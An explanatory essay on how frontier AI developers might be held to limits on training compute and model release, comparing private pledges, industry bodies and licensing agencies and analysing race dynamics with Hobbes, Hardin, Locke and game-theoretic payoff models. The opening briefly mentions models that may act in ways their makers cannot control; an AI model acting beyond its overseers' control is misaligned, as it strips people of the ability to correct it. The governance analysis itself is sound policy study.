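# Central authority or self-governance: what could hold frontier AI developers to limits on compute and model release

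## What developers would have to agree on, and who could hold them to it

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a few, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, largely by building more capable models than their rivals. The leaders of several of these companies say the race is becoming dangerous, because models may soon be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, help people build biological weapons, or act in ways their makers cannot control. However, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, with no assurance that the field becomes safer.

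In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described this bind in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training altogether. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

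In theory, each developer could slow down at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. But competition had produced much of the recent progress, the White House did not want to lose its lead over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The proposals therefore depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Even people who want a slowdown disagree about how much of each is needed. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

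### What a developer can promise

A commitment is a stated promise to act or refrain from acting in a specified way, whether or not anyone can enforce it. "We will be careful" is too vague to count. The commitments discussed here apply at different points in a model's life, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides into two phases. During development, a company designs, trains and refines the model. During deployment, copies of the model do useful work. Release means making the model available outside the company that trained it, either through a service such as a chatbot or by publishing its weights, the internal numbers set during training, so that others can run it on their own hardware. A company can also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

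Developers could agree to cap the compute used in any training run. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and engineers measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in chip-hours. Suppose the cap were 10²⁷ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Doubling the number of chips would cut the time to 58 days but would not allow a larger run. Compute suits this kind of limit because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, chips are physical, countable and made by a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. They also list algorithmic progress among the weaknesses of the approach. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap becomes looser every year.

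A limit could also apply to capability. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman favour limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would then need to agree on how to measure capability, which is much harder than counting operations.

**A limit on using AI to build its successor.** Developers increasingly use their models to do AI research, which raises the worry of recursive self-improvement, where each model helps build a better one, faster and with less human involvement. Anthropic adopted a small limit of this kind in November 2026. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models, according to a passage Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei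 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The rule does not restrict release, so a company could follow it while selling the model from the first day, or break it with a model that no outsider ever sees.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release. Musk has suggested that developers give competitors early access to their models to look for security risks. Both proposals appear in Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Much depends on what happens when a model fails, because a developer that has promised only to run a test could still release the model without breaking its promise.

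Developers could agree to a **waiting period before release**, keeping a finished model off the market for a fixed time even if tests find nothing. For example, a rule could bar the sale of any model until 60 days after its training ends. Anthropic did something looser in late 2026 when it paused the general release of new frontier models, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A pause without a stated length is hard for rivals to match, because they cannot tell whether the company has kept its word or changed its mind.

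### Four questions about any arrangement

Each of these commitments could be imposed by a company on itself or by an outside body. Anthropic imposed the 14-day rule on itself, while Amodei wants a law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for company decision-makers and standard-setting bodies as well as governments, since any of them might set rules on compute.

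A central authority is a body that can set rules for all developers, inspect them and punish them without their consent in each case. In its pure form, no developer may refuse to join. Under self-governance, the parties bound by the rules also make, monitor and enforce them, and in the pure form any developer may stay out. An arrangement can settle separately who makes the rules, who checks compliance, who punishes violations and who may refuse to join, and most of the arrangements on offer mix the two approaches.

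| Arrangement | Who makes the rules? | Who checks? | Who punishes? | Who may refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pledge | The developer | The developer, or an outsider it invites | Nobody formally; staff, customers and the press may react | Every developer |
| Industry body | The members jointly | The body or fellow members | The body, with whatever penalties the members accepted | Every developer; members can usually leave |
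| Industry body under government supervision | The members, subject to a government agency's review | The body, while the agency watches the body | The body, with the agency in reserve | Nobody, if the law makes membership a condition of doing business |
| Licensing agency | Lawmakers and the agency | The agency or testers it authorises | The agency, by fining a developer or refusing or withdrawing its licence | No developer within the agency's reach |

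Even a private pledge can let outsiders do part of the checking, as Anthropic's now does. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. It has since agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But Anthropic wrote the pledge and can rewrite it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he thinks a pledge can spread without an enforcer. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, whose own progress also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic draws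 other companies into the race for superintelligence as well as into its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate.

An industry body replaces separate pledges with a common rule. Hassabis's standards body might go beyond testing and eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Its members would then be competitors agreeing to hold back their products, which a court could treat as an illegal restriction of output under US antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this risk for companies considering such a deal. Developers may therefore need government permission to govern themselves, even if the government writes none of the rules.

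Supervision by an agency moves the body a step further from pure self-governance. American stockbrokers already work under such an arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, writes rules for brokerage firms and examines and fines them, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation, and the agency's power to step in if the body fails is called a public backstop.

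A licensing agency would require a company to get permission before it trained or released a model. Amodei's proposals for US law come close to this. As the Japanese outlet Mynavi News describes them in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a government agency or a government-authorised third party would test frontier models. Officials could then follow defined procedures to block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would not need a permit for every model, but it could not decline the test, which a private organisation might run.

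How central an authority is also depends on whether one considers a single country or the whole world. A US agency could bind every developer in the United States but would have no power over one in China. Unless the two countries set up a body with authority over both, they would have only an agreement that either could abandon. This is why the last step in Amodei's original plan is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and why he warns that compliance would be difficult to verify.

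### What it would mean to sustain a limit

A limit can stay in force for years and achieve nothing. An arrangement should count as sustaining a limit only if most or all of the developers who matter have joined, they keep their promises even when doing so becomes expensive, and the rules are strict enough to meaningfully reduce the risk.

The small number of developers seems to make membership easier to settle, but it also makes each absence more serious, because one company with enough chips can continue the race after the others stop. In September Musk posted "Dario is right", an endorsement that doesn't commit xAI to anything in particular. By October Altman was briefing OpenAI's staff on three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to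 agree.

A company that joins an agreement can still quietly ignore it, and whether anyone would notice depends on what the company promised. The public can see when a company releases a model, but not which models its researchers use internally. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, and outsiders probably couldn't verify a limit on internal research without something like them.

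There is little evidence so far on cost. Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, The Straits Times reported. The company had listed on the stock market that same month, and its shares had already dipped below their offer price, so the decision carried a financial cost. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself when to end it. Holding to the delay would be harder if a rival released a much better model in the meantime. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

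Strictness conflicts with the other three requirements, because a weak rule, such as the 14-day wait, is easier to join, obey and sustain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of one year. These figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers.

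Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, and says even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Häggström scathingly compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic has offered to slow to 85 when it ought to stop the car. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so a rule that strict would have to bind at least one leading developer against its will.

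## The argument that promises fail without an enforcer

The case for binding rivals against their will is much older than AI. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asked what people could safely promise one another if there were no government. He thought they could promise very little. His argument runs through chapters 13 to 15 and 17, and it rests on four premises:

1. Rivals have reason to fear each other. People are close enough in strength that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help. When two of them want something that only one can have, each is safer striking first.
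2. Whoever keeps an agreement first takes a risk. If two enemies agree to disarm and one does so, the other can keep his weapons and attack.
3. Words do not remove the risk. Ambition, greed and anger are usually stronger than the wish to keep a promise.
4. Only a common power removes it, by threatening both sides with a punishment greater than anything they could gain by cheating.

Hobbes concludes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", the sword being a power that can enforce them. By a covenant he means an agreement in which at least one side has to trust the other to act later. The limits that frontier developers have discussed are all of this kind. A company that agrees to cap its training runs has to keep to the cap for months or years, while trusting that its rivals are doing the same.

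Hobbes names three motives for attacking a rival: gain, safety and reputation. An AI company that races only because it distrusts its rivals would stop once it was sure they had stopped, but one that races for revenue or prestige would carry on, because a rival's restraint makes winning easier. Hobbes thinks a few ambitious people are enough to make everyone compete for power, since those who would happily live "at ease within modest bounds" must then build up their own power or be overrun.

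He also denies that small groups are safer than large ones. When each side has only a few people, a small addition can give one side enough strength to win, which encourages it to attack. Frontier developers are probably in this position, because one unusually successful training run could put any of them well ahead.

### The version for shared resources

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that people fear or dislike each other. His main subject was population growth, but the essay is best known for its example of a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and one more animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 2 to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, 0.2, so he comes out 0.8 ahead and adds the animal. If all ten do the same, each earns 1 but suffers damage of 2, and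 so ends up worse off than before.

Hardin's remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected. The coercion can be mild. Parking meters and fines let shoppers occupy a space all day but make it expensive. People grumble about compulsory taxes but support them because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. A developer can likewise ask for a law that would slow it down, yet refuse to slow down as much on its own, without contradicting itself. Amodei does roughly this when he asks for a legal waiting period much longer than the one Anthropic has adopted.

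Hardin thought appeals to conscience were worse than useless, because people who respond to them lose ground to people who don't, and over time the unscrupulous take over. He had in mind a process lasting many generations, but it could be much faster among companies, since a developer that holds back may lose customers and investors within months. If Amodei is right that responsible practices attract recruits, that would work against this effect.

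### Two developers and a fine

Suppose two developers, A and B, have promised each other to obey a limit. Each now chooses once whether to hold (obey the limit) or race (break it), without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The promise doesn't change the payoffs, so racing remains the better choice for both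 A and B.

If an enforcer detects a breach with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*, the expected fine is *pF*. Racing against a rival that holds is then worth 5 − *pF*, which is less than the 3 from holding only if *pF* exceeds 2. Racing against a rival that races is worth 1 − *pF*, which is less than the 0 from holding if *pF* exceeds 1. So once *pF* exceeds 2, holding is the best choice whatever the other developer does.

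Hobbes asked for a punishment greater than the benefit of the breach. The benefit here is 2, so a fine just above 2 is enough only if the enforcer catches every breach. If the enforcer catches half of them, the fine must exceed 4, and if it catches a quarter (*p* = 0.25), the fine must exceed 8. A developer earns only 5 by racing alone, so it might be unable to pay a fine of 8 from those earnings. The enforcer would then need to detect a larger share of breaches or use a different punishment, such as shutting down the model.

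If the fine is too small, one developer could end up racing and treating the fine as a business expense while the other stays behind. At *p* = 0.25 and *F* = 6, the expected fine is 1.5. Racing against a rival that holds is then worth 3.5, which is still more than the 3 from holding, but racing against a rival that races is worth −0.5, which is worse than holding. Each developer therefore wants to do the opposite of the other.

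The fine must also be larger if the enforcer makes mistakes. If it has probability *q* of wrongly fining a developer that kept to the limit, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 2. With *p* at 0.25 and *q* at 0.05, the fine must exceed 10. If there is an even chance that the winner of the race will be too powerful to punish, the original threshold of 8 doubles to 16.

All of this depends on the payoffs, which are invented. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing and likewise warns readers to trust only the order of the numbers in its own table. The order is enough to show that racing is the dominant strategy, but setting a fine would require an estimate of how much a developer actually gains by cheating.

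### Whether a rival would take advantage

Hobbes himself argues that cheating is often foolish. He imagines an opponent, the Foole, who says a reasonable person breaks a promise whenever it benefits him. Hobbes replies that breaking a promise is against reason if the other side has already done its part. In a dangerous world everyone needs allies, and nobody who understood what the cheat had done would accept him as one. He could survive only through other people's mistakes, which he can't reasonably count on, so breaking the promise is unreasonable even if it happens to turn out well.

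In the game above, losing allies works like a fine. If A expected to lose more than 2 in future dealings by breaching, it would keep its promise once B had kept its own, even without an enforcer. This seems to undermine the second premise, because going first is much less dangerous if the other side has good reason to follow.

A defender of Hobbes can answer that people may have good reason to keep a promise and still break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a continuing dispute over why life without government goes wrong in his account. People may be shortsighted, they may be rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, or the passions of a few may drag everyone into conflict. If passion or shortsightedness is to blame, Hobbes can consistently hold that breaking a promise is unreasonable and that whoever keeps theirs first needs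 protection from rivals who break theirs anyway.

The reply to the Foole also works only if others discover the breach and the cheat still needs them afterwards. The Foole's own example is a man who seizes a kingdom and no longer has to care what anyone thinks of him. A developer that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive lead could reason the same way. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect to win a kingdom by rebellion, and that a rebel who does win teaches others to try the same. But a company well ahead of the field might judge its odds differently.

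Anthropic's 14-day rule and its delayed training run fall outside this dispute. No rival promised anything in return, so one that keeps racing has broken no agreement. Hobbes would class the rule and the delay as gifts, made in the hope of gaining friendship or a good reputation.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models several labs that compete for a prize while adding to a risk they all share. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for the group, its rivals slow part of the way, so the first lab gets something in return, unlike in the simple game. The gap between racing and coordination is still very large. Three racing labs get through the takeoff period, when AI capabilities climb steeply, in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Removing the contest between the labs closes over ninety percent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe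 between racing and coordination. These results come from a model tuned so that racing labs spend half their compute on research, not from observations of companies. They support the first premise in one respect, since most of the extra danger in the model comes from rivalry.

### Whether developers face this dilemma at all

In the table, both developers are better off if both hold. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which this is not true in any single round. Two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely, but only 1 each if both develop safely. Their common interest in safety comes from the risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole race. Two players who always choose safety expect 59 each in total, while two who never do expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Always choosing safety is therefore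 better for both only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent, since 87 percent of 68 is about 59.

The threshold is specific to that game, but the same problem would arise in a real negotiation. A developer that thought the risk was small would see no mutual gain in a limit. An enforcer would then be imposing the limit on it, which is harder to justify than helping it keep an agreement it wanted.

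The payoffs may also favor cooperation more than the table suggests. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would be so dangerous that each state would rather hold if the other held. That would make it an assurance game, in which each side cooperates if it is confident enough that the other will. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more cautious. It reports a game-theoretic analysis in which racing is not always a state's best choice, but treats whether the necessary conditions are met today as a separate question. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state may never gain the advantage that racing seems to offer.

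None of this would satisfy a Hobbesian, because fear alone can start a race. A developer that would prefer to keep to the limits will still race if it thinks its rival won't keep to them. The rival need not be greedy; it may believe that the danger is exaggerated. An enforcer makes it safe to comply without guessing what others believe. But if developers want to comply as long as the others do, the enforcer mainly has to reassure them, and something weaker than a sovereign might manage that.

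It might also be possible to take away the reward for winning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs slow to the coordinated pace if every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately, because none can get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A promise to publish everything also raises the question of who would enforce it.

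### Who creates the enforcer

In Hobbes's account, people escape the state of nature by agreeing with one another to hand their power to one person or assembly. But they make this agreement before any enforcer exists, so by his own argument it should be mere words.

The game has the same problem. Suppose setting up an enforcer uses up 2.5 units of payoff in lobbying, negotiation and lost time. The enforcer would raise each developer's payoff from 1 to 3, for a total gain of 4, so it is worth setting up. But a developer that did all the work itself would gain 2 and lose 2.5. If the two shared the work equally, each would come out 0.75 ahead, but each would do better still by leaving it all to the other.

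Hobbes answers that a sovereign can also arise by conquest, when people promise obedience to someone who already has the power to kill them. He considers such a sovereign just as legitimate, and nobody has to trust a fellow citizen to go first. Developers in the United States are in a milder version of this position, because their government already exists and can compel them. They only need to persuade lawmakers to use that power, and a single company that objects can't veto the result. Hardin likewise requires only a majority and complains that defenders of the status quo demand unanimity.

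This answer fails between countries because they have no common government. Hobbes describes kings as living permanently "in the state and posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed at each other and spies at work. He finds this tolerable because kings protect the industry of their own subjects, which spares them the misery of individuals without a government. In an AI race between two countries, that protection could fail if an accident in one harmed people in both. Strictly applied, his argument would then require a world government or a conquest, neither of which is a practical way to limit training runs.

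### Who restrains the enforcer

An enforcer strong enough to frighten every developer might abuse its strength. John Locke raised this objection to absolute rulers in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690). Government is supposed to remedy the bias of people who judge their own cases, he argued, but "absolute monarchs are but men", and an absolute monarch judges his own case with nobody to overrule him. Locke thought it absurd that people would protect themselves from one another and then feel safe under a far more powerful ruler.

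Hardin accepts that officials can be corrupted and says that societies must invent ways to keep them honest. Beryl Crowe's reply, *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* (1969), doubts that societies can do this and describes a common life cycle of regulatory agencies. Public anger creates the agency, and the public then feels reassured and stops paying attention. The organised interests it is supposed to control keep pressing the agency until it serves them, and eventually it draws its administrators from their ranks. Officials at such an agency may fail to detect what their future employers are doing, which would lower *p* in the fine calculation.

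Hobbes replies that even a bad ruler does less harm than a civil war, so people who complain about the burdens of government have forgotten what it saves them from. He also argues that limiting a ruler requires a power strong enough to enforce the limits, and that power is then the real sovereign. If it has limits too, somebody has to enforce those, and so on without end.

The second reply is less damaging to Locke than it looks, because he also wants an enforcer. He agrees that people without a government lack a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out sentences. But he wants the enforcer to govern by published, standing laws and to hear appeals. An agency with authority over AI developers could work like this, since it would answer to the courts and legislature of an existing state. The regress would stop at the state, and the agency would not need absolute power.

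The worry about dividing power still has some merit. Hobbes says that a ruler who keeps the courts but gives up the army cannot enforce the courts' judgments. An industry body that could declare a member in breach but not punish it would have the same weakness. The danger from the enforcer itself is more serious when the government building it also wants powerful AI. That government could hold private developers to a limit that it did not observe itself.

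### What follows if the premises hold

If the developers choose only once and face the payoffs in the table, both race unless something reduces the expected reward for cheating by more than 2. A promise alone does not reduce it. Any penalty would work, whether a fine, the loss of a licence, the departure of key staff or exclusion from future agreements, provided that the developer expects a large enough loss.

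Hobbes's claim that only a common power can make people keep their promises is empirical. He considers the alternatives, chiefly pride in keeping one's word and fear of God or of the people one has wronged, and judges them too weak. Locke thought that people without a government could each punish wrongdoers, though with bias and often at great risk. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that themselves enforced rules on shared resources.

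The other premises also depend on facts that could differ from one limit to the next. How far a developer falls behind if it keeps its promise depends on how long the limit lasts and how quickly the developer can catch up afterward. Whether it wants the limit at all depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. The chance that a violation is detected depends on whether the developer promised to limit its releases or its internal work.

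## When rivals can trust each other without an enforcer

In the game with two developers and a fine, the developers interacted only once. Real developers expect to compete for years, so the fear of losing future allies, which Hobbes relied on in his reply to the Foole, may make them keep their agreements. Game theorists have worked out when that fear is strong enough, and several have applied the results to AI.

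### What a developer has to trust

A developer deciding whether to keep to a limit may doubt a rival's intentions, because cheating is profitable. It may also doubt the rival's competence. A company could sincerely accept a cap on training compute and then exceed it because nobody added up what its separate teams used. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions both sources of distrust. Less obviously, even an honest and competent rival may race if it thinks the developer is about to cheat.

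Contracts, inspections and shared history each help with these doubts in different ways:

| What is in doubt | A contract | An inspection | A shared history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's intentions | Makes cheating expensive, if someone will enforce it | Shows what the rival is doing, though not what it plans | Shows how it behaved under past temptations |
| The rival's competence | Can require records and controls, but not skill | Can find weak controls before they cause a breach | Shows how often it has made mistakes |
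| The rival's belief that you will comply | Tells the rival what you would lose by cheating | Lets the rival see your conduct, if you admit its inspectors | Gives the rival your own record to judge |

A contract that no court enforces can still define a breach clearly, which matters because rivals cannot respond to a breach they cannot recognise. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, raise this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and add that a company may break an agreement without meaning to. They also expect that if one company visibly trusts another more, the other will trust it more in return, and that a visible loss of trust will be returned in the same way.

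A company's record of keeping promises is a weaker guide to its behavior when it has much more to lose. A company that kept a promise that cost it a month of sales has not shown that it would keep one that could end its lead in the industry.

### Repeated dealings and slow discovery

Suppose the two developers play the earlier game in every period, with the same payoffs. Each holds until it discovers a breach, then races forever. A breach stays hidden for *k* periods.

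Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. At *d* = 0.95, a payoff one period away counts for 95 percent of the same payoff today. Write *T* for the payoff from racing alone (5), *R* for both holding (3) and *P* for both racing (1). A developer that always holds gets

*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *d*).

A cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth

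[*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P d*ᵏ] / (1 − *d*).

Holding is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T* − *d*ᵏ(*T* − *P*), or

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the right side is 2/4, or 0.5, so the breach must become known while at least half the value of the future is still to come. At *d* = 0.95, trust holds with a delay of up to 13 periods, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49.

The contest may also end before anyone can punish a cheat, for example because one company fails or wins outright. If the contest has a 10 percent chance of ending in each period, *d* falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and trust can last only if the delay is no more than 4 periods. With a 20 percent chance, which players faced after the fifth round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the longest delay is 2 periods.

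A known end date undermines cooperation even more. In the last period, the developers have no future cooperation to lose, so both race. Both expect this, so they have no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An agreement to pause for exactly twelve months therefore needs to be followed by something the developers would be sorry to lose.

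The formula also overstates how long trust can survive undetected cheating when a breach produces a lasting lead. It assumes that a cheater's payoff returns to 1 per period once its rival finds out, but a developer that has raced in secret keeps the model it built. If the lead raises that later payoff to 2, the right side becomes 2/3 and, at *d* = 0.95, trust survives a detection delay of up to 7 periods instead of 13. If the later payoff is 3 or more, as it would be with a decisive lead, the developer does better by cheating however quickly its rival finds out.

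Rivals must also believe that a breach will bring a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this for a pause between two countries. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 3.2. If one restarts development and the other finds out in time, the other does better by restarting too than by waiting, so its threat to do so is credible. The example also assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both race and 10 percent if neither does. Each country still does better by racing alone than by pausing together, so a large shared danger does not automatically remove the temptation to cheat.

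A developer that cheats might still hope for forgiveness, since both sides would gain by keeping to the limits again. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, because it can stop a misunderstanding from turning into permanent distrust. Forgiveness need not ruin the deterrent if enough racing comes first. If a breach stays hidden for four periods and *d* is 0.95, six periods of racing after its discovery are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

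### When each would hold if it were sure of the other

*The Manhattan Trap* treated the race between states as an assurance game, in which each side would rather hold if the other held. For two developers, the payoffs might be:

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *h* be the probability that A assigns to B holding. A expects 4*h* from holding and 3*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 + *h*, from racing. Holding is at least as good when 4*h* ≥ 2 + *h*, so A holds only if it thinks B will hold with probability at least 2/3. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3*h* from holding and 1 + 4*h* from racing, so racing is better even if A is certain that B will hold. Trust can help in that game only if the developers meet again.

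Askell and colleagues use an inequality of this form to identify five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which is *h*, and the other four concern the payoffs: a larger gain from holding together, a smaller loss from holding alone, a smaller gain from racing alone and a worse result if everyone races. In the table above, changing any one of these four payoffs by one point in the direction described lowers the confidence that A needs from 2/3 to 1/2. For instance, a developer that could catch up quickly after holding alone might get 1 instead of 0. Askell and colleagues expect close competition among the leaders to make cooperation harder, because there is more to gain by betraying a rival who is only just ahead or behind. They also think very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

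Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. Suppose A thinks B will either hold until it discovers a breach or race from the start, and A has the same two options. With the payoffs of the repeated game and *d* at 0.95, the confidence A needs depends heavily on how long a breach stays hidden:

| Periods before discovery | Confidence A needs that B will hold |
|---|---|
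| 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 13 | 90% |

Trust can in principle survive when cheating takes 13 periods to discover, but a 15 percent doubt about the rival is enough to destroy it. Faster discovery makes cheating less attractive and limits how long an honest developer gets nothing while its rival races, so it helps even a developer that has no intention of cheating.

### Pledges that wait for other signatures

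A developer can avoid being the only one to limit itself by making its promise conditional. For example, it might pledge to cap its training runs only once three named rivals have signed the same pledge.

In an assurance game this may be enough, because once everyone has signed, each developer wants to hold as long as it believes the others will. But a developer that plans to race would also sign to encourage its rival to hold, because in the table above it gets 3 if the rival holds and only 2 if the rival races. The signatures are more credible if signing requires a concession, such as letting inspectors in.

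A prisoner's dilemma is harder. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in that game. If A commits not to race, B simply races and gets 5. The paper describes a mechanism that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010, in which each player's commitment depends on the commitments of the others. If such pledges are binding, a developer that signs gets 3 when its rival also signs and 1 when it doesn't, while a developer that refuses gets 1 either way, so signing never leaves a developer worse off. However, racing alone would still yield 5 once the pledges take effect, so either an enforcer or the fear of losing future cooperation has to make them binding. A conditional pledge solves the problem of who goes first in both games, but the temptation to cheat remains in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the assurance game.

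If four developers make their pledge conditional on all four signing, none can stay out and profit from the others' restraint, but any one of them can block the agreement. Requiring only three signatures makes the pledge easier to trigger but leaves the fourth developer free to race. Outsiders should also be able to check whether the condition has been met. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, a pledge that Askell and colleagues cite as an attempt to avoid a harmful race. But OpenAI itself would have to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to qualify.

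A common pledge has a practical advantage over separate deals, because four developers would need six agreements to cover every pair. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that having few labs makes breaches easier to observe but does not remove the cost of setting up and verifying each deal. It also warns that cooperation can increase the expected damage if it speeds up research. Rivals that trust each other might share discoveries instead of slowing down.

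### What the models of AI races add

The games so far leave out how a developer trades safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential attempt to include this from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams also have a level of enmity *e*, which ranges from 0, where they do not care who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

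Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε*/*n* to the chance of disaster, because the team would have won one time in *n* anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

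More information increases the danger in this example. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the formulas give a disaster risk of 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity reduces that risk to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. But the teams in the model choose only once and cannot make promises or punish a breach, so the model cannot show whether an agreement would last.

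More recent work also treats the number of competitors as a danger. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed in 2026 that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

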